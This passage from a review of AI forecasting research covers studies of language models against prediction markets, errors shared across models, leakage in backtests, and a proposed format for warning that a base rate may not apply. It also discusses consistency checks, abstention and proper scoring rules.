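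Nel's other headline result is that four of the five models had worse Brier scores than a forecaster who always stated the overall 40% frequency of "yes". This result is less reliable. GPT-5.2 gave a figure above 90% on about 100 questions, and its answers to those were right 72% of the time even though only 34% of the outcomes were "yes". It probably answered "no" with 90% confidence in many cases, and the scoring treated this as a 90% chance of "yes". If so, the scores exaggerate how badly the four models did. The error rates among confident answers don't have this problem, because they depend only on whether each answer was right.

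Accuracy also varied by subject. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 79% of 47 entertainment questions but only 36% of 11 cryptocurrency questions. Eleven questions are too few to show much, and the whole test covered just 46 days.

A forecaster needs recent news to notice a break, but news can also suggest breaks that have not happened. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2026), Karkar and Chopra gave four models 150 questions, 25 on each of six subjects, first without news and then with up to ten extracts from news articles. The table shows the four models' average accuracy.

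| Subject | Without news (%) | With news (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47 | 59 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 |
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 |

One question changes a model's accuracy on a subject by four points, so even the larger differences amount to about three questions per model. The individual mistakes are more informative. Asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, one model answered "no" with 85% confidence. When given headlines saying such a rise was likely, it switched to "yes" with 65% confidence, which was wrong. A similar switch followed headlines about record share prices. The people who forecast an election in Myanmar overreacted to news in much the same way.

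Another mistake came from an ambiguous name. A question asked whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news, the model treated MATS as an academic programme that usually opened applications then, and correctly answered "yes". The search returned many articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and these led the model to switch to the wrong reference class and change its answer to "no". Unusual questions may be especially prone to this error, since a search can easily find more about a better-known thing with a similar name.

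### When a model disagrees with the market

If an AI forecaster's estimate is far from the market price, one may reflect information that the other doesn't. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets at five dates in each market's life. The models could not see the price. Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate, differed from the market by more than 20 percentage points in 303 of its 750 forecasts with web search.

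| Market's view | Strong disagreements | Claude closer to the outcome | Claude's Brier score compared with the market's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss-up (price from 40% to 60%) | 68 | 81% | 48% lower |
| Fairly uncertain (30–40% or 60–70%) | 52 | 65% | 17% lower |
| Nearly certain (below 10% or above 90%) | 81 | 20% | 72% higher |

Claude's disagreement with the market helped when the market was unsure but hurt when the market was nearly certain. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use it to detect breaks from historical base rates, because a break matters most when everyone thinks the answer is obvious, and in those cases Claude was usually wrong to disagree.

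The 20% success rate is still higher than the market prices implied. When the price is below 10% or above 90%, Claude can disagree by 20 points only by moving towards the unlikely outcome, so its forecast ends up closer than the market's only if that outcome occurs. The prices implied that this would happen less than 10% of the time, but it happened about 20% of the time. Claude can still score worse than the market if it moves too far. Suppose the market gives an event a 5% chance, Claude gives it 45%, and such events happen in 20% of cases. By the formula used earlier for Brier scores, the penalty is 0.0625 for following Claude and 0.0225 for following the market. A forecaster who moved only part of the way, to 20%, would do better than both.

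These figures are too uncertain to use as a rule. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The same market can also appear up to five times, so the 16 successes behind the 20% figure may come from only a few surprising events. Kalshi markets also vary in quality. Claude did best just after they opened, when few people had traded, and every model did much worse than the market on the day before closing.

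In the same experiment, search improved the overall results of all ten models, most strongly on economic questions, but it made seven of them worse on politics. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market on political questions without search, but its Brier score was 48% worse than the market's when it could search. Both this study and Karkar and Chopra's suggest that an AI forecaster should give fresh news different weight on different subjects.

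### Disagreement among AI advisors

Disagreement among several AI forecasters may be another sign that historical base rates no longer apply. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) examined 928 forecasts of how the prices of 232 assets, mostly shares, would change over about three months. Ramdowar founded the company behind iPulse AI, the platform that produced the forecasts, and has a commercial interest in it. All seven "advisors" used Google's Gemini models but were instructed to follow different approaches, such as looking for accounting risks or studying economic cycles.

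Ramdowar divided the forecasts into quarters by how much the advisors disagreed. The errors below are in percentage points.

| Disagreement | Error of the advisors' average | Error from predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Second quarter | 13.14 | 13.09 |
| Third quarter | 16.10 | 15.81 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 |

The advisors disagreed most about assets whose prices moved a lot, which are hard for anyone to forecast. Their error doubled from the quarter of cases with the least disagreement to the quarter with the most, but the error of a no-change forecast, which ignores the advisors, rose by about the same amount. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that disagreement reveals when the advisors in particular are unreliable.

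A forecaster could often have seen this from past prices alone. The average error was 7.97 points for the quarter of assets with the lowest past volatility, compared with 10.31 for the quarter with the least disagreement. But almost all of that advantage came from the first of four overlapping periods, so it may not last.

The test was unlikely to show that the advisors knew something extra. Half of their average forecasts were for a change of about three percentage points or less, so their errors had to be close to those of the no-change forecast. Across the whole sample, the advisors did slightly worse than no change, with an error of 15.15 points against 14.99. Disagreement might be more informative among forecasters with some skill.

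Comparing disagreement among AI forecasters with a simple baseline is useful for any subject. If they disagree about a country's inflation, the forecaster using their predictions should check whether they usually disagree that much about countries with volatile inflation. Only disagreement beyond the usual amount suggests that conditions may have changed. Lahiri and Sheng's result on inflation forecasts implies that even then, the spread of forecasts doesn't reflect shocks that all the forecasters miss.

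### Why many models can be wrong together

As with image classifiers, averaging several runs of one model doesn't remove errors that every run shares. Suppose a change in conditions has raised an event's probability to 60%, but a model's answers still center on 10%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Averages of five answers would also center on 10%, but their standard deviation would be only about two points, which would make the wrong forecast look more reliable.

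Models from different companies can share errors too, because they learn from much of the same public text. Just before or after a historical pattern breaks, nearly all of that text describes the old pattern, so every model may have learned the same outdated base rate. Companies also train their models in similar ways, and bots that search for news often find the same articles.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula used for the yield curve, three models with errors this correlated carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand would carry only as much as 1.3.

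Spiro concludes that the models behave like "a single oracle with noise". But the correlation of 0.77 between their errors does not by itself show that they make the same mistakes, because he defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Suppose that every event has a 30% chance of happening, and two forecasters each miss that figure by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Their errors will still have a correlation of about 0.9, because both forecasts are far too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't.

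Other figures in the study do suggest shared mistakes. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their Brier scores were between 0.16 and 0.18, compared with 0.084 for the Metaculus crowd. If the crowd's error was unavoidable, the correlation between the models' remaining errors is about 0.5, by a rough calculation. Some of that may reflect missing information, because the crowd had access to news and the models did not. All three models are also now old.

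FutureEval shows that adding more bots to a team can make its forecasts worse. In summer 2026 the ten best bots averaged −0.26 against the Pros, but all 274 bots together averaged −12.08, according to Wilson. In spring the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored about −2. Scores then fell as teams grew to about 50 bots, and changed little beyond that size. Luck in choosing the best bots is unlikely to explain the spring pattern, because Metaculus selected them by their results on a separate set of questions.

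The combined forecast for a yes/no question was the median, so a few very inaccurate bots could not have made it much worse. If the weaker bots' errors had been independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, most would have cancelled out. The errors probably went in the same direction on many questions, though the published scores don't prove it. In spring, 65 of the entrants were Metaculus's own bots, and they all used the prompt that favours the status quo.

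A small team of strong and different models is therefore better than a large crowd of similar ones. In *TimeSeek*, averaging Claude Opus 4.5 with the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 closed 40% of the gap between Claude and the market, although no pair of models beat the market overall. Even a strong team may be poor at detecting breaks, because its members were chosen mainly for their results on ordinary questions, where staying close to the base rate usually works.

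### What goes wrong in tests on past breaks

Breaks are rare, so researchers may want to test AI forecasters on famous past ones, such as the 2021 inflation surge. In such a backtest, the model has to forecast as if it did not know what happened, but its training data may describe the outcome, as in Stevanović's test with simulated economists. Spiro flagged 27% of his questions as probable leaks because all three models answered them correctly with more than 95% confidence.

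Removing the flagged questions worsened the models' Brier scores from 0.16–0.18 to 0.21–0.25. That correction probably goes too far, because it removes confident answers only when they were right. Some of the removed questions may have been easy, since the crowd's score also got worse without them, from 0.084 to 0.100. The models' real ability probably lies between the two sets of scores.

Leaks are likely to be worse for breaks than for ordinary events because people write more about breaks afterwards. If a model can detect 30% of breaks without having seen the outcomes, but has memorized the outcomes of half the breaks in the test, it will appear to detect 50% + (50% × 30%) = 65% of them.

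Web searches can leak outcomes as well. Karkar and Chopra set their search tool to return only articles from before each question's creation date, but some later ones still appeared and had to be removed. Lee and colleagues used a similar date filter, so leaks could account for some of Claude's success on toss-up markets. Leaks can't have been very common, or Claude would have done better when it disagreed with a nearly certain market.

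The choice of questions causes a separate problem. Karkar and Chopra started with about 10,000 questions and kept 392. They dropped markets with little trading, then used a language model to discard questions that were too local or did not fit one of six subjects. These filters removed many useless questions, such as bets on a daily coin toss, but health was not one of the subjects, so they might also have removed an early question about a new virus. Many breaks from historical base rates never become questions, because nobody thinks to ask about them in time.

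Researchers who choose past breaks with hindsight have the opposite problem, because their test contains too many breaks. The warning signal in the first section caught 60% of breaks and gave false alarms in 10% of ordinary cases. In a test with 20 breaks and 20 ordinary cases, it would give 12 correct warnings and two false ones, so 86% of its warnings would be right. In normal use, with breaks in 5% of situations, only 24% of its warnings would be right. If the test contained only breaks, a model that always predicted a break would get a perfect score.

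When an AI system's forecasts are made and saved before the outcome, the outcome can't leak into them. Ramdowar's study used an archive of such forecasts, and FutureEval builds one every season. If the archive keeps every question, including the many on which nothing unusual happened, researchers can also count false alarms. Because breaks are rare, it may take years to collect enough of them to compare two systems, and by then developers will probably have replaced both.

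## How an AI forecaster can report that its reference class may not apply

Researchers can use saved forecasts to check whether an AI system's warnings were accurate, but only if each warning includes something testable. If the system gives a 20% chance that a named condition will change, researchers can compare many such warnings with how often the conditions changed. They can't do this with "This situation is unusual," which no outcome could prove wrong.

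### What a useful warning contains

Alexander asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, after some philanthropists started a project to end respiratory infections. It gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. It relied mainly on history, such as 50 years of failed vaccine research. But it also called the project "genuinely novel" and said that halving colds would be extremely hard unless AI transformed the pace of progress.

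Those remarks suggest that the record of failure might be a poor guide, but the answer gave no probability for the acceleration and no forecast for what would follow. The 7% could mean that AI makes no difference. It could also come from a 10% chance of an acceleration, with a 40% chance of success if it happens and 3% if it doesn't. A reader who later learned of a breakthrough in AI should keep the forecast at 7% in the first case and raise it a great deal in the second.

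To see what a fuller warning would look like, suppose an AI forecaster is asked in September whether a country's parliament will miss the 31 December deadline for passing its budget.

| Part of the warning | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference class | The country's annual budgets |
| Size and period | 38 budgets from 1988 to 2025, one of them late |
| Condition that may change | The government has always had a majority, but a small coalition party may leave |
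| Evidence | The party's leader threatened this in a speech on 3 September |
| Probability of a break | 20% that the party leaves before the budget vote |
| Forecast if the old pattern holds | 5% |
| Forecast if it breaks | 60% |
| Overall forecast | 16% |

All three inputs come from the rule of succession. One late budget in 38 gives (1 + 1)/(38 + 2) = 5%. In neighbouring countries, coalition parties carried out five of 28 similar threats, which gives 6/30, or 20%. Governments there that had lost their majority passed 11 of 18 budgets late, which gives 12/20, or 60%. With these inputs, the mixture formula from the first section gives 16%.

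A reader who knows more can replace one figure and keep the rest. Someone who has spoken to party members and thinks there is a 50% chance of a departure would get 32.5%. The condition also has to be an event that people can recognise when it happens. "Political instability" is too vague, because two readers could disagree about whether it had happened.

In October the party's only minister resigns. Suppose such a resignation comes before 60% of departures, but also happens in 10% of cases where the party stays. The probability of a departure rises to

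(0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%,

and the overall forecast to 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 60% = 38%.

The party leaves in November, but parliament still passes the budget on 20 December. September's forecast of 16% gets a Brier score of 0.0256, worse than the base rate's 0.0025, so by this measure the warning looks like a mistake. The separate figures give a fairer picture. The forecaster was right that the party might leave, and the country now has one budget that passed on time without a majority, so the next estimate for a government without a majority should be 12/21, or 57%.

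### Four ways to respond

For a yes/no question, the forecaster should usually just shift the probability, as in the example. The 16% already includes the doubt about the reference class, and anyone who has to act on the forecast can use that number.

For a numerical question, the forecaster needs to widen the interval, but often on one side only. Suppose the forecaster must also predict the interest rate on the country's ten-year bonds. The forecast is a bell curve centred on 3% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points if the party stays, and one centred on 5% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points if it leaves. Ignoring the threat gives a 90% interval from 2.5% to 3.5%. With a 20% chance of a departure, the interval runs from 2.5% to 5.4%. The forecaster should publish both curves as well, because there is only about a 3% chance of a rate near the middle of that interval, between 3.7% and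 4.3%. Adaptive intervals, which widen after misses, work better for a series of forecasts with regular outcomes than for a single question like this.

Abstaining makes sense when the user can drop the question or has a better forecast available. An investor who is unsure about one share can buy another, but a finance ministry can't skip its budget. If the AI forecaster declines to answer, the ministry will probably fall back on the historical 5%, which the forecaster had reason to doubt. Lee and colleagues therefore describe a choice between forecasting, searching for more information first, and deferring to the market price. Deferring is sensible when many people are trading, but most questions have no market.

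Having a person review the question is worth the cost when they can find out something the AI system can't, such as by calling a party official. Suppose a review costs $300, 24% of warnings are right, and the reviewer acts in time on half of those, saving $5,000 each time. The average saving per review is 0.24 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $600, twice the cost. If only 5% of warnings were right, the average saving would be $125, less than the cost. The reviewer should add a fact or correct a figure rather than simply overrule the system, since most of the bail judges who simply overruled a formula made the results worse.

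### Prompts that ask for base rates

The easiest way to get better warnings would be to change the instructions. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested different instructions on 100 real questions that closed in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. They first compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability on four models, then tried more complicated prompts on six. The table shows how some of these prompts changed the average Brier score, which was about 0.21 (lower is better).

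| Prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Decline if the question can't be forecast | 0.000 |
| Give new odds assuming that each of several related statements is true | +0.023 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

The two base-rate prompts helped a little, but their effect was statistically significant only in the simpler of two analyses. The last two prompts were clearly harmful. This raises doubts about the warning format above, which also asks for forecasts under different assumptions. The harmful prompt that superforecasters wrote told the model to "be creative" in choosing its statements and did not ask how likely each one was, so a remote possibility could count as much as a probable one. The budget warning avoids this by giving the departure a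 probability. But the complete format is still a proposal, and developers should test it before relying on it.

When the prompt allowed them to abstain, models declined to answer about 160 of 400 times. Schoenegger and colleagues compared the remaining answers with answers to the same questions under the plain prompt and found no difference. Permission to abstain therefore did not improve the answers the models gave, but this comparison doesn't show whether they skipped the right questions.

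Newer systems still rely on such instructions. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) prompts the model to start from the reference class and to label each piece of evidence as an established fact, a plausible inference or a guess. *AlphaBet* (2026) warns the model that both overconfidence and "reflexive hedging" will lower its score. A developer could easily add a request for the probability that the reference class no longer applies.

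### Consistency checks

A forecaster's answers to related questions can contradict one another, and anyone can notice this before the outcome is known. If an AI forecaster puts the chance of a late budget at 25% when asked directly, but its answers about the coalition party imply 16%, at least one of its figures is wrong.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten checks of this kind on questions from forecasting sites and questions that a model wrote from news articles. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the check based on the mixture formula on 47% of the question sets from forecasting sites. A contradiction counted as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving the two main US parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency.

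Models that passed more checks generally had better Brier scores, but the strength of the link varied greatly between checks. Inconsistency on the check that P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.92 with the Brier score, depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. For the mixture check, the correlation ranged from −0.11 to 0.77. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, accuracy did not reliably improve.

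In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ran a stricter test on 15 models. They asked for the probabilities of various share price movements, then calculated the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the answers. One model gave 40% and 38% to two neighbouring ranges but 82% to the two combined. The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

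Their most useful result for base rates is that the model's answers became more consistent when the prompt included how often past returns had fallen in each range. The answers became much less consistent when the prompt instead told the model to count those frequencies itself, start from them and then apply judgement. A developer should therefore probably calculate the base rate with ordinary software and give it to the model.

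Consistency checks are poor at detecting that a base rate no longer applies. A model with no information about the coalition dispute could give a late budget a 5% chance however the question was worded, and an on-time budget 95%, and its answers would be perfectly consistent. The checks are better for finding arithmetic errors in a warning than for judging whether the warning was warranted.

### Models that review other forecasts

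A second model could look for forecasts that ignore a change. *The Forecast Critic* (Bhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models by showing them graphs of past data with a forecast attached and asking whether the forecast was reasonable. On 500 artificial graphs, half of which contained a deliberate error, the best model had an F1 score of 0.88 and a human expert had 0.97. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

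The models had particular trouble spotting forecasts that left out the effect of a known event. When past promotions had raised sales and another promotion was coming, they often failed to notice that the forecast didn't include another rise. In the budget example, a reviewer would most need to catch this kind of mistake.

Bhan and colleagues also tried the method on 1,000 real sales forecasts. At first the models flagged most of them as unreasonable, so the researchers told them to flag only obvious errors. The share flagged then ranged from 2% for one model to nearly 40% for another. The median error was 17% to 74% higher for flagged forecasts than for the others, depending on the model. That is encouraging, but products with erratic sales are harder to forecast anyway, so a reviewer could do as well just by flagging the most jagged graphs.

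### Choosing which questions to answer

In selective prediction, a system answers only the questions on which its confidence is high. To test this, researchers rank the questions by the system's uncertainty, drop the most uncertain ones first, and plot the average error on the rest against the share still answered. They call this plot a risk–coverage curve, where "coverage" means the share of questions answered, not the share of outcomes inside an interval. The error falls as the system answers fewer questions if the ranking is informative, and stays roughly flat if the ranking is random.

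Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, applied this to real economic and tourism data. They trained a second model to predict, from the recent shape of a series, whether the next forecast would have an unusually large error. The table shows one forecasting model's average percentage error, as a fraction, on monthly tourism figures. The last column drops the worst forecasts with hindsight, so no method could do better.

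| Share answered | Second model | Recent variability of errors | Interval width | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| 90% | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.291 | 0.241 |
| 80% | 0.249 | 0.255 | 0.304 | 0.214 |
| 60% | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.325 | 0.172 |

Dropping the forecasts with the widest intervals made the average error worse, because in these data those forecasts tended to have smaller errors. The second model did well, but a much simpler measure, how much the recent errors had varied, gave most of the same improvement. When 60% of the forecasts were kept, the simple measure achieved 52% of the possible improvement and the second model 63%. Only the difference is evidence that the second model had learned something more. To do this well, the second model also needed some earlier results from the tourism data, and such results would be missing just after a break.

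For yes/no questions, the best evidence comes from *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026). It tested ways to predict when a language model would beat an existing forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model, using 4,974 resolved questions. It scored each method by how often it ranked a question where the language model beat the existing forecast above one where it didn't, so random guessing would score 50%. The models' stated confidence scored 46% to 50%, depending on the model. The size of their disagreement with the existing forecast scored 59%, and an estimate based on their past results scored 68%.

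The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than the existing forecasts', but combining the two sources improved on the existing forecasts by 3.4%. Tiwari and colleagues set the weights from past results and used the existing forecast alone until at least 150 questions had resolved. The models' combined weight averaged 20% in markets or crowds with few participants and 3% in those with the most. A warning from an AI forecaster should therefore usually count for more in a market with few participants. The forecaster should also give its warning before it is shown the market price, because showing the model the existing forecast roughly halved the value it added.

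These were real questions, but the researchers collected the models' answers afterwards, and the models could not search for news. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the improvement was similar in size but not statistically significant.

Work outside forecasting also suggests that developers should check whether each model's confidence tracks its accuracy before using it to decide when to abstain. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) provides an extreme case. When each model answered only the 30% of questions on which it was most confident, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 92.7% to 98.7%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 85.3% to 55.1%. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a separate program that chose which factual answers to show helped on one set of questions, but its benefit on a second set was unproven.

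Some methods guarantee that the error rate among answered questions will stay below a chosen limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses earlier questions with known answers to set the threshold for answering. Its guarantee, like that of conformal prediction, fails when new questions stop resembling the earlier ones.

*FinAbstain* (Torres, Cheng and Huang, 2026) proposes a more complete system for financial forecasts. When its sources are weak or contradict each other, the system would look for more evidence, abstain, reduce the amount invested or refer the case to an analyst. This covers most of the responses a forecaster might want. But the paper's results, including 69% accuracy on the 72% of cases the system answers, are all simulated, so they are not yet evidence that it works.

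### Whether the warnings improve the forecasts

Comparing errors on questions with and without a warning can mislead, because the flagged questions may simply be harder to predict. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% on every flagged question and 5% on every other one, and is perfectly calibrated on both. The expected Brier scores are 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the flagged questions have more than four times the error even though no reference class has failed. A useful warning has to predict more error than a simple measure of difficulty does, such as p(1 − p) for a yes/no question or past volatility for a price. The seven AI advisors' disagreement about share prices failed this kind of test.

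A better method is to save two forecasts for every flagged question, one with the warning and one without. In the budget example these are 16% and 5%. If the true chance is 5%, moving to 16% worsens the expected Brier score by (0.16 − 0.05)² = 0.0121. If it is 60%, the move improves the score by 0.55² − 0.44² = 0.1089. With a share r of such warnings being right, the forecaster breaks even when

r × 0.1089 = (1 − r) × 0.0121,

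so r = 10%.

The forecaster had put the chance of a break at 20%, so the warning would not worsen its score even if breaks happened only 10% of the time. For any mixture scored this way, if the forecasts under each assumption are correct, the warning improves the score when breaks happen more than half as often as the forecaster states. Moving the forecast all the way to 60% would improve the score only if more than half of the warnings were right.

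The result depends heavily on the 60%, which is usually the least certain figure. If the true chance after a break were only 30%, moving to 16% would gain 0.0429, and more than 22% of warnings would have to be right for the move to help.

A forecaster also needs many questions to see the benefit. Suppose 16% is the correct probability for every flagged question, and the outcomes are independent. The warnings improve the total score only if more than 10.5% of the events happen. Over 20 questions, there is about a 36% chance that two or fewer will, which would make good warnings look harmful. Over 100 questions, the chance of such a misleading result is about 6%.

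### Incentives to warn too often or too little

A forecaster that flags a break in every case will never miss one. In Nemkova's conflict study, Llama 3.3 did the equivalent by predicting an escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries with little news coverage. It caught every escalation, but only 25% of its alarms were right. A score that counts only missed breaks would reward this, just as accuracy alone favoured GPT-4o in the countries where it never raised an alarm.

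Scoring the stated probability of a break avoids both problems. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defines as one that gives forecasters their best expected score for stating what they believe. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper. The table shows the expected penalty under each rule when 5% of questions involve a break.

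| Stated chance of a break, every time | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| 0.1% | 0.0499 | 0.346 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores both heavily penalise a forecaster that always gives 50%, but the logarithmic score is better at discouraging false certainty about rare breaks. If a forecaster believes a break has a 5% chance but reports 0.1% to look decisive, its expected Brier penalty rises by only 5%, while its expected logarithmic penalty rises by 74%. The drawback of the logarithmic score is that a single break the forecaster had called nearly impossible can dominate its overall score.

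Neither rule works unless someone can tell afterwards whether the break occurred, which is another reason to name an event such as a party leaving a coalition. For a vaguer change, such as voters becoming less loyal, researchers can still compare the saved forecasts with and without the warning.

Forecasters may prefer to express doubt as a range, such as a 5% to 60% chance. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proves that no scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about such a range. The only rules that never reward dishonesty give every forecast the same score. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about forecasters that report a whole distribution of possible probabilities. A range can still help a reader, but a tournament should score the overall forecast and the probability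 of a break, each as a single number.

Abstention also needs a penalty. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 5% on 80 questions and 50% on 20. Its expected Brier score is 0.088, but if it can skip questions without penalty, it can cut this to 0.0475 by dropping the 20 hard ones, without knowing anything more. A tournament can prevent this by scoring each skipped question as if the forecaster had given a fallback set in advance, such as the market price or the old base rate. In the budget example, a forecaster that believed 16% would then expect a worse score from skipping the question than from answering it, because the skip would be scored as a forecast of 5%.
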